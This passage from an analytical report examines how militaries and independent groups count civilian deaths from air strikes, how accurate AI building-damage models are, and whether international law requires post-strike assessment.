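A simple threshold can also distort the total, even if reviewers judge each case perfectly. Suppose they assess ten allegations and give each a 40 percent chance of being true. They will reject all ten, although about four are probably true. If the chance were 60 percent each, they would accept all ten, although about four are probably false. Allegations with little evidence behind them tend to end up below the threshold, so a military that gathers little evidence will usually report less harm. (Later sections deal with statistical corrections for harm that nobody detected.)

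Reviewers must also decide whether the dead were civilians. The department leaves out people who have lost their protection by taking part in hostilities, which is reasonable when there is good evidence that they did. But reviewers can apply the exclusion to whole groups. After a strike at Baghuz in Syria in 2019, the Pentagon's review reportedly classified all the adult men at the site as fighters, armed or not. Inkstick, citing anonymous officials quoted in The New York Times, criticizes this as a failure to presume that people are civilians when there is doubt. If reviewers adopt such a rule, they cannot find that the strike killed a civilian man, however much video they have.

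The same issue affects the strikes that the United States began in 2025 on boats allegedly carrying drugs. US Southern Command reported no civilian casualties for that year. Whether this is true depends mostly on whether the people on the boats were civilians, and very little on the weapons' accuracy.

Finally, a commander approves the assessment or sends it back, and can order a full investigation if questions remain. Full investigations are rare. Airwars found little more than a dozen among more than 1,000 assessments that the US military released from the war against the Islamic State (ISIS) in Iraq and Syria. The others were shorter reviews meant for a fast-moving campaign. The military can reopen a case if new information comes in, as it did with El Buur.

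### How outside investigators count the dead

Independent recorders usually start with reports from the place that was hit. Airwars' researchers search local-language news and social media every day for claims of civilian harm and archive what they find, since posts often disappear. They look for names, photographs and details of the victims' lives. Relatives are often the best source because they had to identify the dead themselves. The family of Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, who was killed in a 2024 American strike, told Airwars that they had to do this.

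Airwars' *Methodology* also explains how its researchers locate an incident. They compare photographs or video of the damage with satellite images, looking for features that appear in both, such as a water tower or an unusual roof. They record an exact location only if the images prove it. A report that a bomb hit a particular school isn't enough, even if the school is easy to find on a map, because the bomb may have landed next door.

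Recorders can use names to combine several lists without counting people twice. Suppose local news reports name 40 people killed in a neighborhood and the hospital lists 35, with 25 names appearing on both. Adding the lists gives 75 deaths, but they name only 50 people. Arabic names can have several English spellings, and cousins may share a name, so recorders also compare ages, parents' names and, where a civil registry provides them, identity numbers. Hospital and registry records usually have better details than social media posts, but they will miss people whose bodies are still under rubble or whose families buried them without telling anyone. They also rarely show whose weapon killed someone, or whether a man of fighting age was a fighter.

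Airwars gives each incident a provisional grade, so that readers can see how good the evidence is:

| Grade | What Airwars looks for |
|---|---|
| Confirmed | A military has accepted responsibility for the harm |
| Fair | Two or more credible sources, and a likely or confirmed strike nearby on that date |
| Weak | A single source, and a confirmed strike nearby on that date |
| Contested | Competing claims about who was responsible |
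| Discounted | Evidence that the dead were combatants, that someone else was responsible, or that no civilians were harmed |

The top grade, "confirmed", means that the responsible military has admitted the harm. An incident with ten named victims, photographs and an exact location can still be graded only "fair" if the military denies it. The share of confirmed incidents therefore partly measures how willing a military is to admit harm.

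Outside counts have other weaknesses. Airwars acknowledges that it often can't follow up or verify claims. The coalition against ISIS generally gave only the largest population center in a province as the location of a strike, which made it easier for researchers to blame the wrong air force. Counts can also be too high because armed groups have reasons to describe dead fighters as civilians, or too low because remote areas with poor internet access may produce no reports at all.

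Groups that send people to the site can resolve some of these doubts, but they work slowly. Mwatana, a Yemeni human rights organization, spent four years investigating 12 American operations in Yemen. According to The Intercept (2021), its researchers conducted nearly 70 interviews, often visited sites soon after the attack, and collected medical records and photographs. At that rate, Mwatana would need five years to investigate the 15 incidents in Yemen from 2025 that US Central Command was still assessing in February 2026. An article in Responsible Statecraft (2021) on Mwatana's findings acknowledges that independent investigators can cover only some cases, and that many families will never meet one.

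Even remote recording has trouble keeping up with a very intense war. Airwars director Emily Tripp writes in CIPS's *Civilian Harm, Accountability, and the Battle for Truth* that her organization has identified more than 15,000 incidents of civilian harm in Gaza since October 2023 and published over a thousand of them.

### Comparing the military's counts with independent ones

The coalition's own data indicated that 89 of its more than 14,000 air strikes in Iraq had killed civilians, or about one in 157 (Democracy Now!, 2017). The journalists Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal tested this figure in *The Uncounted*, an 18-month investigation for The New York Times Magazine (Khan and Gopal, 2017). They visited nearly 150 strike sites in northern Iraq, whether or not anyone had complained about the strikes, between April 2016 and June 2017, soon after ISIS had lost control of the area. They interviewed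 hundreds of people, photographed bomb fragments, studied satellite images and looked for ISIS targets nearby. They also gave coalition analysts the coordinates and date ranges of all 103 strikes in three areas and examined the responses.

They found that one in five of the strikes they identified had killed civilians. This is more than 31 times the official rate:

(1/5) ÷ (1/157) = 31.4

The 103 strikes were not a random sample. All three areas had been under ISIS control, and strikes there may have been more dangerous to civilians than strikes on desert roads, which also count toward the coalition's rate. The unit is also inconsistent, because the coalition's definition of a "strike" could cover one bomb on one vehicle or dozens on a compound. Even a random sample of this size would have a margin of error of roughly 8 percentage points around one in five, so the true rate could be as low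 as 12 percent, which would still be about 19 times the official figure. These problems make 31 an unreliable multiplier for the whole war, but they seem unlikely to account for most of the gap.

A strike in Mosul shows how an official count can leave out civilian deaths. In September 2015, coalition aircraft bombed two neighboring houses in the city and killed four members of the Razzo family. The same day, the coalition posted a video of the strike on YouTube and described the buildings as a car-bomb factory. Basim Razzo, who survived, recognized his own house and his brother's. The video accurately showed that both weapons had hit the buildings the crew had aimed at. But the coalition didn't include the four deaths in its civilian count until journalists raised the case. It later admitted the mistake, according to Airwars' *Counting the Uncounted* (2017).

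In *Hidden Pentagon Records Reveal Patterns of Failure in Deadly Airstrikes*, also for the Times, Khan (2021) later examined the Pentagon's confidential assessments of more than 1,300 reports of civilian casualties in Iraq and Syria, dated September 2014 to January 2018. The newspaper also visited more than 100 casualty sites. It found hundreds of deaths that the files didn't include, according to WNYC Studios' *Military Documents Show U.S. Airstrikes Have Led to Thousands of Civilian Deaths*. AFP's *Pentagon documents reveal 'deeply flawed' US air war* (2021) reported that none of the records the newspaper received contained a finding of wrongdoing or disciplinary action.

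Khan and Gopal started with strikes, so they could estimate how often strikes killed civilians. The 2021 review started with allegations the military had already received, so it is better evidence of how reviewers went wrong but weaker evidence about strikes that nobody reported. It also uncovered a failure to look for patterns across cases. According to New America's *The Civilian Casualty Files* (2021), military officials admitted that they had never analyzed the assessments together. Reading many files together can show that crews keep making the same misidentification, which an officer who reads only one file might attribute to bad luck. *U.S. Department of Defense Civilian Casualty Policies and Procedures*, an independent review by the research organizations RAND and CNA, treats this kind of learning as a main reason to improve post-strike assessment.

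In Syria, the coalition took more than a year to acknowledge one of its deadliest strikes. Airwars reported in June 2018 that the coalition had quietly admitted killing at least 40 civilians near Raqqa in March 2017. Until that admission, the coalition's published total did not include these deaths.

CIPS notes that Britain still says it has evidence of killing only one civilian in its decade-long campaign against ISIS, although it supported the Americans in the destruction of Mosul and Raqqa. A government can truthfully say this if it looks for very little evidence, so the figure can't be read as an estimate of how many civilians British forces killed.

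### The latest American admissions

In August 2026, the Pentagon acknowledged that US operations killed 153 civilians and injured 243 in 2025, all in the three Yemen strikes, compared with two killed and two injured in 2024 (Al-Monitor, 2026). The attack on the port of Ras Isa on April 17 killed 80 people, and the one near Saada on April 28 killed 68. Human Rights Watch (2026) identifies the Saada target as a detention center for migrants and calls for both attacks to be investigated as possible war crimes.

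Airwars' *Research* page described the Pentagon's admission as covering "more than 140 civilians in just two strikes." The Pentagon's figures for those strikes, 80 deaths at Ras Isa and 68 near Saada, add up to 148. However, while the table in its document lists 68 killed and 47 injured near Saada, the text below lists 47 killed and 68 injured. If the document's overall total of 153 deaths is correct, the table must be right, because the total also includes 5 deaths in Sanaa.

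The total for 2025 may still rise. Human Rights Watch counts another 18 incidents under investigation, three in Somalia and 15 in Yemen. The military learned of all 15 in Yemen from reports by nongovernmental organizations.

The 2026 war with Iran offers less to compare so far. In May, Admiral Cooper told senators that there was "one active civilian casualty investigation from the 13,629 munitions." The Intercept (2026) identifies it as the inquiry into the strike on the school at Minab, which killed more than 150 people. Airwars has tracked about 1,000 incidents of harm across 14 countries in the same war, but that figure covers all the warring parties, so it can't be compared directly with Cooper's. His figure counts the investigations his command had open and isn't a casualty rate.

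Central Command may also be less able to find out which civilians were harmed. Air Force Times cites a Politico report that Hegseth cut Central Command's civilian casualty assessment team from ten people to one. The commander overseeing the war said that the US had no means of corroborating reports of strikes on hospitals and schools. The Intercept (2026) reported in May that the Pentagon's inspector general had noted that the military stopped funding a database that could have helped it corroborate such reports.

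### How the military explains the gaps

The Department of War says its figures for civilian harm differ from those of outside groups because they use different information and methods. Some groups visit sites and interview people, while others rely heavily on media reports. The department thinks such evidence can be incomplete or inaccurate by itself. It says its own reviewers consider this evidence along with intelligence and operational plans that outsiders can't see. The coalition in Iraq similarly objected that independent estimates relied on local news and distant testimony instead of specific intelligence.

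This explanation is partly right. If a bomb kills a family in a town where American and Iraqi aircraft are both operating, the American log may be the best evidence of who dropped it. Intelligence may also show that a man whose neighbors call him a shopkeeper was storing rockets. An outside count that lacks this information could easily be too high.

But extra information helps only if it is correct. In the Razzo case, the coalition had video, intelligence and a strike plan, all of which supported its belief that two family homes were a bomb factory. The objection about distant testimony also has little force against Khan and Gopal, who went to the sites. The military assessed its own 2025 strikes in Yemen from afar. When Mwatana sent Central Command its findings, the command replied that it was "confident that each airstrike hit its intended Al Qaeda targets and nothing else." The aircraft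 may well have hit what they aimed at, but Mwatana's complaint was that some of the people there had nothing to do with al-Qaeda.

In several of the cases above, outsiders supplied the information that led the military to raise its count. In other cases, secret intelligence may have shown that an outside group had wrongly counted a fighter as a civilian. Outsiders can't tell how common those cases are without access to the files.

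### The Barisha strike

One disputed case involves Maven. On a night in October 2019, American special forces raided the compound of the ISIS leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near Barisha, in northwestern Syria. About 300 meters away, a 35-year-old man named Barakat was on his way home in a vehicle with two friends. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, reports that most American surveillance was focused on the compound, and that Maven detected the vehicle after human observers had missed it. The ground commander then called in an attack. Helicopters fired on the vehicle, killing Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. Barakat lost his right arm and some use of his left hand.

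Barakat told the US broadcaster NPR that the three of them were farm laborers who had just finished a day's work at an olive press. The military rejected his claim. It opened a second review after an NPR investigation but never released the results.

Many allegations fail because nobody can establish the time, the place or the aircraft involved. This one should have been easy to match to a strike, since the incident happened during one of the best-known raids of the war. There was also a survivor to interview. The main questions are who the men were and whether the commander had good reason to think they were a threat. The owner of the olive press, hospital staff, phone records and a search of the wreckage for weapons could help answer them. The military presumably has aircraft video and a record of what the commander knew.

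Under the "more likely than not" standard, as the Pentagon now describes it, Barakat's account gives reviewers a reason to believe that the strike harmed civilians, even though it isn't proof and he has an obvious interest in being believed. To reject it, they would need stronger reasons to believe that the strike did not harm civilians. They may have had such reasons, but nobody outside the government can judge that while the second review stays secret.

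It is also unclear what the case implies about the software. If Maven marked the vehicle as a vehicle, a test of the model would count the detection as correct, even if everyone inside was a farm laborer. The commander, not the software, decided to treat the vehicle as a threat. But by Shabibi's account, the Americans would not have seen it at that point without Maven. If he is right, the software either revealed a danger that human observers had missed or led to an attack on three civilians who might otherwise have been spared, depending on whether the men were fighters or laborers.

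Shabibi's headline makes a broader claim, that civilian deaths rose when the military introduced AI. The timing doesn't show that the software caused the rise, because the number and kind of strikes may also have changed. Airwars concludes more cautiously, from its analysis of early military AI in Somalia, that there is no evidence the AI reduced harm. Barisha isn't evidence for either side until someone establishes who was in the vehicle.

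## Using AI to assess damage

If AI lets a military strike more targets than its analysts can check, perhaps AI could do the checking too. This is reasonable for building damage, because software can compare images of a whole city much faster than people. It is less promising for civilian deaths and mistaken identity, which often leave no trace that a satellite can record.

### How the software works

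Most published methods start with two satellite images of the same place, one from before the event and one from after. The images have to line up, because an error of 5 meters can put the outline of a house over the street beside it. Guo, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbourhood shortcuts in building damage assessment from very-high-resolution satellite imagery*, had to shift their later image of İslahiye, a town in Turkey, because it was up to 5 meters out of place.

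A neural network then compares the images and gives each building a probability for every damage level, and the map shows the most likely level. If a building gets 40 percent for "destroyed" and 30, 20 and 10 percent for the three lower levels, the map shows it as destroyed, even though the network gives a 60 percent probability that it isn't.

Since 2019, the standard dataset for this research has been xBD, which contains about 850,000 building outlines from 19 natural disasters. Its four damage levels are no damage, minor damage (such as visible cracks), major damage (such as a partly collapsed roof) and destroyed. xView2, the best-known contest in the field, used the same data, and its winner combined several neural networks.

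*Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (Cioppa, Blua and colleagues, 2026) points out that the lines between damage levels are often hard to draw from above. Another common scale includes "possibly damaged," which describes the annotator's doubt more than the state of the building. Some researchers suggest counting these buildings as intact, which lowers the damage total even if the software makes no errors.

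Radar satellites send out their own microwave pulses and can image the ground through clouds and in darkness, when ordinary cameras can't. An intact building reflects the pulses in much the same way each time the satellite passes, but if the building is reduced to rubble, the strength and pattern of the echo change. Researchers have used series of images from Europe's Sentinel-1 radar satellites to map war damage across Ukraine.

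Language models can merge fifty damage reports into a list of sites that may need another strike, but they add no new observations of those sites. If a summary leaves out the word "possible" from an estimated damage assessment, the reader will mistake the estimate for confirmed damage.

### Measured accuracy

Guo and colleagues compared nine models on the 53,850 buildings that xBD reserves for testing. They used a score called macro-F1. For each damage level, it combines precision (P) with recall (R), the share of buildings at that level that the model found:

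F1 = 2PR ÷ (P + R)

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each damage level, so rare levels count as much as common ones. A perfect model scores 1. The nine models scored between 0.79 and 0.82, and the winner of the xView2 contest, whose code dates from 2020, still scored highest.

Damage usually comes in clusters, so a model can do well by giving each building the same label as its neighbors. To test for this, the researchers looked separately at damaged buildings where less than a quarter of the neighbors were damaged. The models missed 32 to 50 percent of these. They gave the right damage level to at least 94 percent of buildings that matched most of their neighbors, but to only 38 to 47 percent of damaged buildings whose neighbors were mostly at other levels.

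The researchers also cut buildings out of the images and pasted them, unaltered, into other streets. They tested seven of the models this way, leaving out floods because xBD defines flood damage partly by the surrounding water. The surroundings changed how the models labeled the buildings. They labeled intact buildings as damaged in 73 to 87 percent of cases when the buildings around them were heavily damaged, but recognized damaged buildings in only 11 to 23 percent of cases when the neighboring buildings were intact.

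Two further tests used harder data. One used *BRIGHT* (2025), a dataset that pairs an ordinary image from before a disaster with a radar image from after it. The other used data from İslahiye, in Turkey, which was hit in February 2023 by earthquakes that were not in any of the models' training data.

| Test data | Models | Macro-F1 | Damage found |
|---|---|---|---|
| xBD, ordinary images | 9 | 0.79–0.82 (four levels) | 50–68% of isolated damaged buildings |
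| *BRIGHT*, radar after the event | 5 | 0.74–0.79 (three levels) | 8–12% of isolated damaged buildings |
| İslahiye, ordinary images of an unfamiliar event | 3 | 0.35–0.48 (three levels) | 1–32% of destroyed buildings |

The earthquakes destroyed 72 of the 2,496 buildings in the İslahiye test. The weakest model found one of them, and the other two found 22 and 23. A program that labeled every building intact would be right 93 percent of the time and have a macro-F1 of 0.32, only slightly below the weakest model's 0.35. On the edge of town, one model labeled 11 of 38 intact buildings as damaged because snow had turned the ground around them white.

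The earthquake damage in İslahiye resembles damage from an air campaign in that much of it was isolated. About 43 percent of the damaged buildings stood among mostly intact ones, compared with 10 percent in xBD's disasters other than floods. Guo and colleagues expect isolated damage to be typical of armed conflict, but leave tests on conflict damage for future work. *Changes in Gaza* (2025) uses images from a war to introduce a dataset with six categories of damage and construction, and reports strong results for its own method. Good results in Gaza wouldn't show that the method works in Iran, though, since Cioppa and colleagues still list unfamiliar events and regions as an open difficulty.

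If a model fails to detect that a building was hit, a military could strike the ruins again. It could also log an intact target in a damaged street as destroyed. These models tend to miss a damaged house in an otherwise untouched neighborhood, such as one hit by a stray bomb. Military analysts know where they aimed and often have video, so their error rates may be lower than the researchers'.

Guo and colleagues reduced some of the faults by adding two small classifiers to each existing model. One gets an image of the building with almost nothing around it, and the other trains on buildings with swapped surroundings. In İslahiye, this raised macro-F1 to between 0.49 and 0.52, but the improved models still missed more than half of the destroyed buildings.

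An older remedy is to retrain a model on artificial images, each with one damaged building pasted into an intact scene. The retrained model found 88 percent of the pasted buildings when tested on images of the same kind. It did no better than before on real buildings that differed from their neighbors, yet a company selling such a model could truthfully advertise the 88 percent.

### What is known about military use

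RUSI lists both collateral damage estimates and post-strike assessments among the tasks that Maven's AI tools "augment or perform". The same platform may therefore produce both the forecast of harm and the later check on it. RUSI says the level of automation varies by task, but does not specify it for either of these.

Klare makes a more specific claim, that Maven can turn damage reports into new target lists. This describes the system after it was combined with Claude, a language model from Anthropic, in late 2024. Klare names no source and doesn't say how often officers used the feature in Iran or how many of its proposals were wrong. The government has since barred Anthropic from military work, so even good data on Claude might not apply to its replacement.

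Officials and companies have said much more about speed than about accuracy. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, called Maven "revolutionary" at a conference held by Palantir, Maven's maker. The process he described there, as Klare quotes it, runs from identifying a target to striking it and does not include damage assessment. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on how Maven had performed in Iran, according to Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026).

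Ukraine's government also promotes AI for this work. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *What is the kill chain* defines the kill chain as everything from detecting a target to assessing the outcome, and says AI helps make strikes more effective. This is good evidence of what the ministry wants, but not a measurement of AI's effect on strikes.

Outsiders often can't learn which strikes involved AI, so they would find it hard to measure the results. When Airwars asked about the 2024 strike that killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, the US military replied that it had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of 85 strikes that an official had described as targeted with AI. If the military really can't tell, it can't compare those strikes with the others either.

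### What a damage map leaves out

Even a perfect damage map wouldn't show how many people died. An analyst could estimate deaths from the number of collapsed houses, but the result would depend on a guess about who was inside, as the collateral damage estimate did before the strike. Ten collapsed houses with six residents each would mean 60 deaths if everyone was at home and nobody survived, and none if the families had fled a week earlier.

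Drone video can show people outdoors, but software that sorts them by appearance doesn't establish who they were. In Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, an interactive story about a fictional attack, four people load crates onto trucks. The software labels them military-aged males because of their size and the way they walk, but the label would also fit most civilian men who do this kind of work.

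Images can help show what a building was used for. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, relaying a Bloomberg report, says satellite images had shown a playground, sports markings and separate entrances at the school years before the attack. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, argues that AI probably wouldn't have made this mistake. His sources say that reviewers who notice something odd can request a detailed computer-vision comparison of old and new images. The sources didn't know whether anyone had requested one at Minab.

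Albergotti is probably right that software could have detected the new walls. But someone would have had to use it to check whether the site had changed since analysts last classified it, which is a different task from rating the damage at a set of coordinates. The military could run the same comparison after a strike and have a person review any mismatch. This would be a useful check on the identity of buildings, but it would not help identify a man killed in a car.

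### When one system selects targets and assesses the results

A check is of little use if it can only agree with the original decision. In the earlier example, a classifier flagged 60 objects as missile launchers, but 15 of them were trucks. If the military strikes all 60 and then checks its choices by running the same classifier on the same images, the classifier will count 60 launchers again, and its precision will appear to be 100 percent instead of 75.

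A partly independent check would do better. Let p be the true precision and a the share of false positives that the check wrongly confirms. If the check also confirms every real launcher, then:

apparent precision = p + (1 − p) × a

If 75 percent of the targets were right and the check repeated 20 percent of the errors, the apparent precision is 80 percent, which is fairly close to the true figure. But a command that knows only the apparent precision can't work out the true one. An apparent precision of 98 percent could mean that 90 percent of the targets were right and the check repeated 80 percent of the errors, or that only 60 percent were right and the check repeated 95 percent.

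When a truck has been struck after being misidentified as a launcher, new images can reduce the chance that the damage assessment repeats the error, because the wreckage may look like a truck even if the vehicle didn't. But if the assessment software takes the label "launcher" from the target record and only rates the damage, it will always repeat the error. If the military later retrained the classifier on these results, the training data would label the trucks as launchers.

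*Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, which Airwars published with the AI Now Institute in July 2026, shows how several tools can contribute to one mistake. Its six-stage story ends with post-strike assessment. Early on, software flags a disused community center, and a phone enters the area and sends a text. A translation tool renders part of the message as "launching soon." An analyst who doesn't speak the dialect can't reach a translator. Another program gives the phone's registered owner, Christo, a risk score of seven out of ten, just enough to classify him as a member of the opposing army. The analyst has three minutes to review the evidence and skips part of it.

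Suppose the military attacks the trucks and uses the same records to assess the result. The log already contains a threatening message, a high score and four military-aged males. A damage model then adds an entry marking the trucks as destroyed. The entries support one another, but none establishes what the message meant or what was in the crates. To find that out, the military would need a competent translator, the remains of the cargo or someone who knew Christo.

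In Democracy Now!'s *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*, Heidy Khlaaf, AI Now's chief AI scientist, says that flaws in one algorithm carry over into others, and that people under pressure tend to accept the output without corroborating it. She also puts the baseline accuracy of such systems at 30 to 60 percent, without naming a task or a test. That range can't be true of all military AI, because accuracy depends heavily on the task. The nine damage models correctly assessed at least 94 percent of the easy buildings and did far worse on the hard ones.

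Adding a second model may not help much, because it may make the same mistakes as the first. Guo and colleagues' nine models came from eight published methods with quite different designs, and all of them did badly on isolated damage. In another experiment, they combined one ordinary classifier with two more of the same kind. Macro-F1 rose from 0.785 to as much as 0.799, but the average accuracy on isolated buildings, damaged and intact, rose only from 66.9 percent to at most 67.4 percent.

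People can repeat each other's errors too. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which relays a Los Angeles Times investigation, says staff reviewed the Minab building several times but nobody updated the target database. An analyst had noted the changes there in 2019, but in a tool that wasn't linked to the database.

Whether the check draws on different information therefore matters more than whether a person or a program does it. Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that they hope to compare targets automatically with public services such as Google Maps and have people look into any mismatch. This might well have worked at Minab, since Albergotti notes that even a scan of Iranian business listings turned up the school.

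### Faster and wider coverage

Automation could still save a lot of work. Copernicus, the European Union's Earth observation program, produces damage maps within hours of a disaster. Cioppa and colleagues say human experts still make most of these maps by eye, which is costly and hard to scale up when several disasters happen at once.

Software could sort the sites before analysts look at them. At the Iran pace of 340 targets a day, a command able to check 50 would leave 290 unexamined. If all 290 were damaged buildings, and the best detection rate for isolated damage on xBD carried over, software would find the damage at about 197 and leave 93 for people to check. The analysts still couldn't handle them all, but their list would be much shorter, and some of the time saved could go to interviewing survivors. The command would have to record the 93 as "no damage detected", not as "undamaged".

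Independent investigators may gain even more, because they usually have no drones over the site and no access to strike logs. In *'The violence leaves a mark'*, Pultarova (2026) writes that satellites make it harder for totalitarian regimes to hide their crimes. One of the Ukraine radar projects released its tool as open-source software, so other researchers can use it and check it for errors. *Near–Real-Time Conflict-Related Fire Detection in Sudan Using Unsupervised Deep Learning* (2025) uses a method that doesn't need labeled examples, which are scarce in a new war.

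These tools can help investigators decide where to look for witnesses and work out when an attack happened. If a family says a bomb hit their house on May 3, images from May 2 and May 4 may support the account. If an automated damage map doesn't show the house as damaged, that is weak evidence against the family's account, because the radar models in the *BRIGHT* test missed about nine out of ten damaged buildings that stood among intact ones. Maps that use radar images from both before and after an attack may do better, but an investigator should still look at the house before rejecting the family's report.

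## What law and military policy require after a strike

No treaty expressly requires an attacker to find out afterwards whether a strike hit the right target. The closest requirement is an old rule that, after an engagement, the parties must search for the dead when circumstances permit and record whatever could identify them. An air force with nobody on the ground can rarely do this, and the rule is meant to let families know what happened to their relatives, not to check the attacker's intelligence. The better argument for a duty to assess starts from the precautions an attacker must take before the next strike.

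### Article 57 and the states it binds

Those precautions are listed in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Before then, lawyers had to derive them from custom and a broad reading of older treaties, as Quéguiner recounts in the *International Review of the Red Cross*.

Under Article 57, armed forces must take "constant care" to spare civilians in all military operations, including attacks, troop movements and other preparations for combat. People who plan or decide on an attack must also "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military objective. They must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the expected harm to civilians would be excessive.

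More than 170 states have joined the protocol, including the United Kingdom and the Netherlands. The United States, Israel and Iran have not, but they are still bound by customary law, the rules that arise from the general practice of states. Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, thinks the verification rule is probably part of customary law, both in wars between states and in those against armed groups. The United States accepts a duty to take feasible precautions, but its Law of War Manual lets commanders weigh the time, resources or money a precaution would require. Many specialists reject money as a consideration.

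The cancellation rule gives assessment a clear legal role while an attack is under way. If a crew fires one missile at a supposed barracks and sees children run out, it must not fire a second. Similarly, staff considering another strike the next morning can't ignore a new image that shows a playground. But the rule applies only once the mistake "becomes apparent," and a crew that has already turned its camera to another target won't see the children.

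### The argument for a duty to assess

A wider duty, covering strikes that are already over, has to be inferred. The argument runs as follows:

1. An attacker must do everything feasible to verify each target.
2. Verification depends on information, including information about how reliable the attacker's sources are.
3. The results of earlier strikes show how reliable those sources are.
4. An attacker who keeps striking on the strength of the same sources must therefore find out those results, where feasible, and act on them.

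The treaty text settles the first step, and the second has good support. A committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for the war crimes prosecutor in The Hague concluded that commanders must set up an effective system to collect and evaluate information about potential targets. *Precautionary measures in urban warfare* (2019), a post on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), interprets Article 57 as requiring that information be obtained well before an attack. Wolf adds that the duty covers every stage where a mistake can occur, from choosing a classifier to locating the person it flagged. Otherwise, he argues, an attacker could carefully check whether a factory was military and then lawfully bomb a similar-looking factory from too high up to tell them apart.

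Several writers also treat past results as part of the information a commander needs. Flanagan (2022), writing about enemies who use human shields, holds that forces still have to adapt their precautions to lessons from experience. Peter Margulies argues in *Benchmarks for Reducing Civilian Harm in Armed Conflict* that systematic efforts to reduce harm fall within the duty of constant care. The ICRC's *Guidelines on Investigating Violations of IHL* give preventing future violations as one purpose of investigating past ones. (IHL is international humanitarian law, another name for the law of armed conflict.)

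Suppose a database lists 400 buildings as barracks. A command strikes 100 of them, checks 20 of those, and finds that four were schools or clinics. It can no longer rely on the other 300 entries as it did before, and would have to get fresh images of those buildings or not strike them. If it had checked none of the 100, it would have no new reason to doubt the remaining entries.

Whether a command must collect information, and not only use what it has, is contested. A skeptical lawyer could agree that the command must not ignore the four mistakes but deny that it ever had to look for them. The best reply is that the duty to "do everything feasible to verify" already obliges attackers to collect information, which is why they send drones to watch a target before they strike it. If attackers had to consider only the mistakes they already knew about, a command could reduce its legal obligations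 by checking less.

### What AI adds to the argument

Wolf argues that the first precaution to consider with a classifier that relies on indirect signs, such as a person's phone habits, is to establish its rate of false positives, meaning the share of flagged people or objects that are not lawful targets (one minus the precision). Without that figure, a commander can't tell how much a further safeguard would achieve. Halving the error spares 100 of every 1,000 people or objects flagged if two in ten are wrong, but only five if one in 100 is wrong. Wolf also argues that using the system may amount to an indiscriminate attack if the rate is extremely high and human reviewers don't correct it. A command that has never measured the rate can't rule this out, and indiscriminate attacks are illegal even when avoiding them would put the military at a disadvantage.

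Wolf doesn't discuss post-strike checks, and a military could measure the rate in other ways. It could test the classifier on old data, although precision changes when lawful targets become rarer. Or it could thoroughly investigate a sample of flagged people before attacking any of them, which could spare those wrongly flagged. His argument therefore gives more direct support to a duty to measure errors than to a duty to assess strikes. Once a campaign is under way, though, its results are among the few sources of evidence about how the classifier performs in that war.

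In *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2026), Natali Gbele argues that commanders who rely on AI to process intelligence have to verify the reliability of the system as well as the target. She grants that finding errors afterwards may improve later practice, but her main concern is that users can't easily see how an opaque system reached its classification while they are still deciding whether to strike.

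The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has worried mostly about what such systems do to human judgment. Zhou (2024), an ICRC legal adviser, writes in *Artificial intelligence in military decision-making* that the way these systems work makes it harder for people to exercise judgment at all. According to Hudson, the ICRC has also recommended after-action reviews, and re-testing or suspending an AI system when concerns emerge about its reliability, safety or compliance with the law. States are free to reject these recommendations.

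### Objections to the duty

Article 57 sets out the duties of people who plan, decide on or carry out an attack, and lawyers judge them on the information available at the time. When Britain ratified the protocol, it declared that commanders must base their decisions on the information "reasonably available to them at the relevant time."

This is a good defense for an officer who has already approved a strike, but a much weaker one for an officer approving the next, since the earlier results are available by then if anyone has looked. It still limits the inferred duty, which protects people who might be hit later but does nothing for the families of the dead. If an attacker is about to stop fighting, verification gives it no reason to examine its last raid, however many people the raid killed.

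Another objection is that what is "feasible" depends on circumstances. States commonly define it as what is practicable or practically possible, taking into account humanitarian and military considerations. A drone kept over a ruin is unavailable for other missions, and an army without drones can't be blamed for not using them to check its strikes.

Wolf's test is whether the humanitarian benefit of a precaution outweighs its military disadvantage. The benefit of assessing past strikes depends heavily on how many strikes are still to come. Suppose one in five entries on a target list is wrong, and checking 100 past strikes would reveal a fault that, once fixed, would halve the error rate. The fix would spare 500 wrongly listed places if 5,000 targets remained, but only one if ten remained. The case for a duty to assess is therefore strongest in long campaigns that draw thousands of targets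 from the same database or classifier.

Commanders in those same campaigns will say that they have no time for assessment, but they partly choose their own pace. An attacker that lacks the means to establish that a target is military must not strike it. An article in JUSTICE, the magazine of the International Association of Jewish Lawyers and Jurists, suggests that the rapid pace at which AI proposes targets may fall short of the duty to exhaust all feasible means of avoiding harm. Andersin (2025), in *The Use of the ‘Lavender’ in Gaza and the Law of Targeting*, similarly concludes that commanders must take enough time to verify what the software recommends. Both discuss checks before a strike, but a command that has no time to check either before or after could make time by striking less often.

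The argument makes a reasonable case for checking at least a sample of strikes when an attacker keeps relying on the same source of targets, but it doesn't show that every strike needs an assessment. No international court appears to have ruled on the question, and governments tend to describe assessment as good practice rather than a legal obligation.

### The duty to investigate

States have a recognized duty to investigate suspected war crimes. The Geneva Conventions require them to search for people accused of "grave breaches," such as willful killing, and to prosecute them or hand them over for trial. Cohen and Shany (2011), in *Beyond the Grave Breaches Regime*, argue that the traditional focus on grave breaches is misplaced and that the duty to investigate extends to alleged violations of many other rules of humanitarian and human rights law.

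It is less clear what should trigger an investigation and how thorough it must be. The difficulties Lubell (2019) lists in *Guidelines on Investigating in Armed Conflict* include obligations that are only implicit, a lack of detailed standards, and differences between domestic legal systems. His slides present the project that produced the guidelines on investigations. The Geneva Academy began the project in 2014, and the ICRC later joined.

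Human rights law adds obligations for some states. In 2021, the European Court of Human Rights held that Germany had a duty to investigate a 2009 air strike near Kunduz, Afghanistan, that a German colonel had ordered. It also found Germany's investigation adequate.

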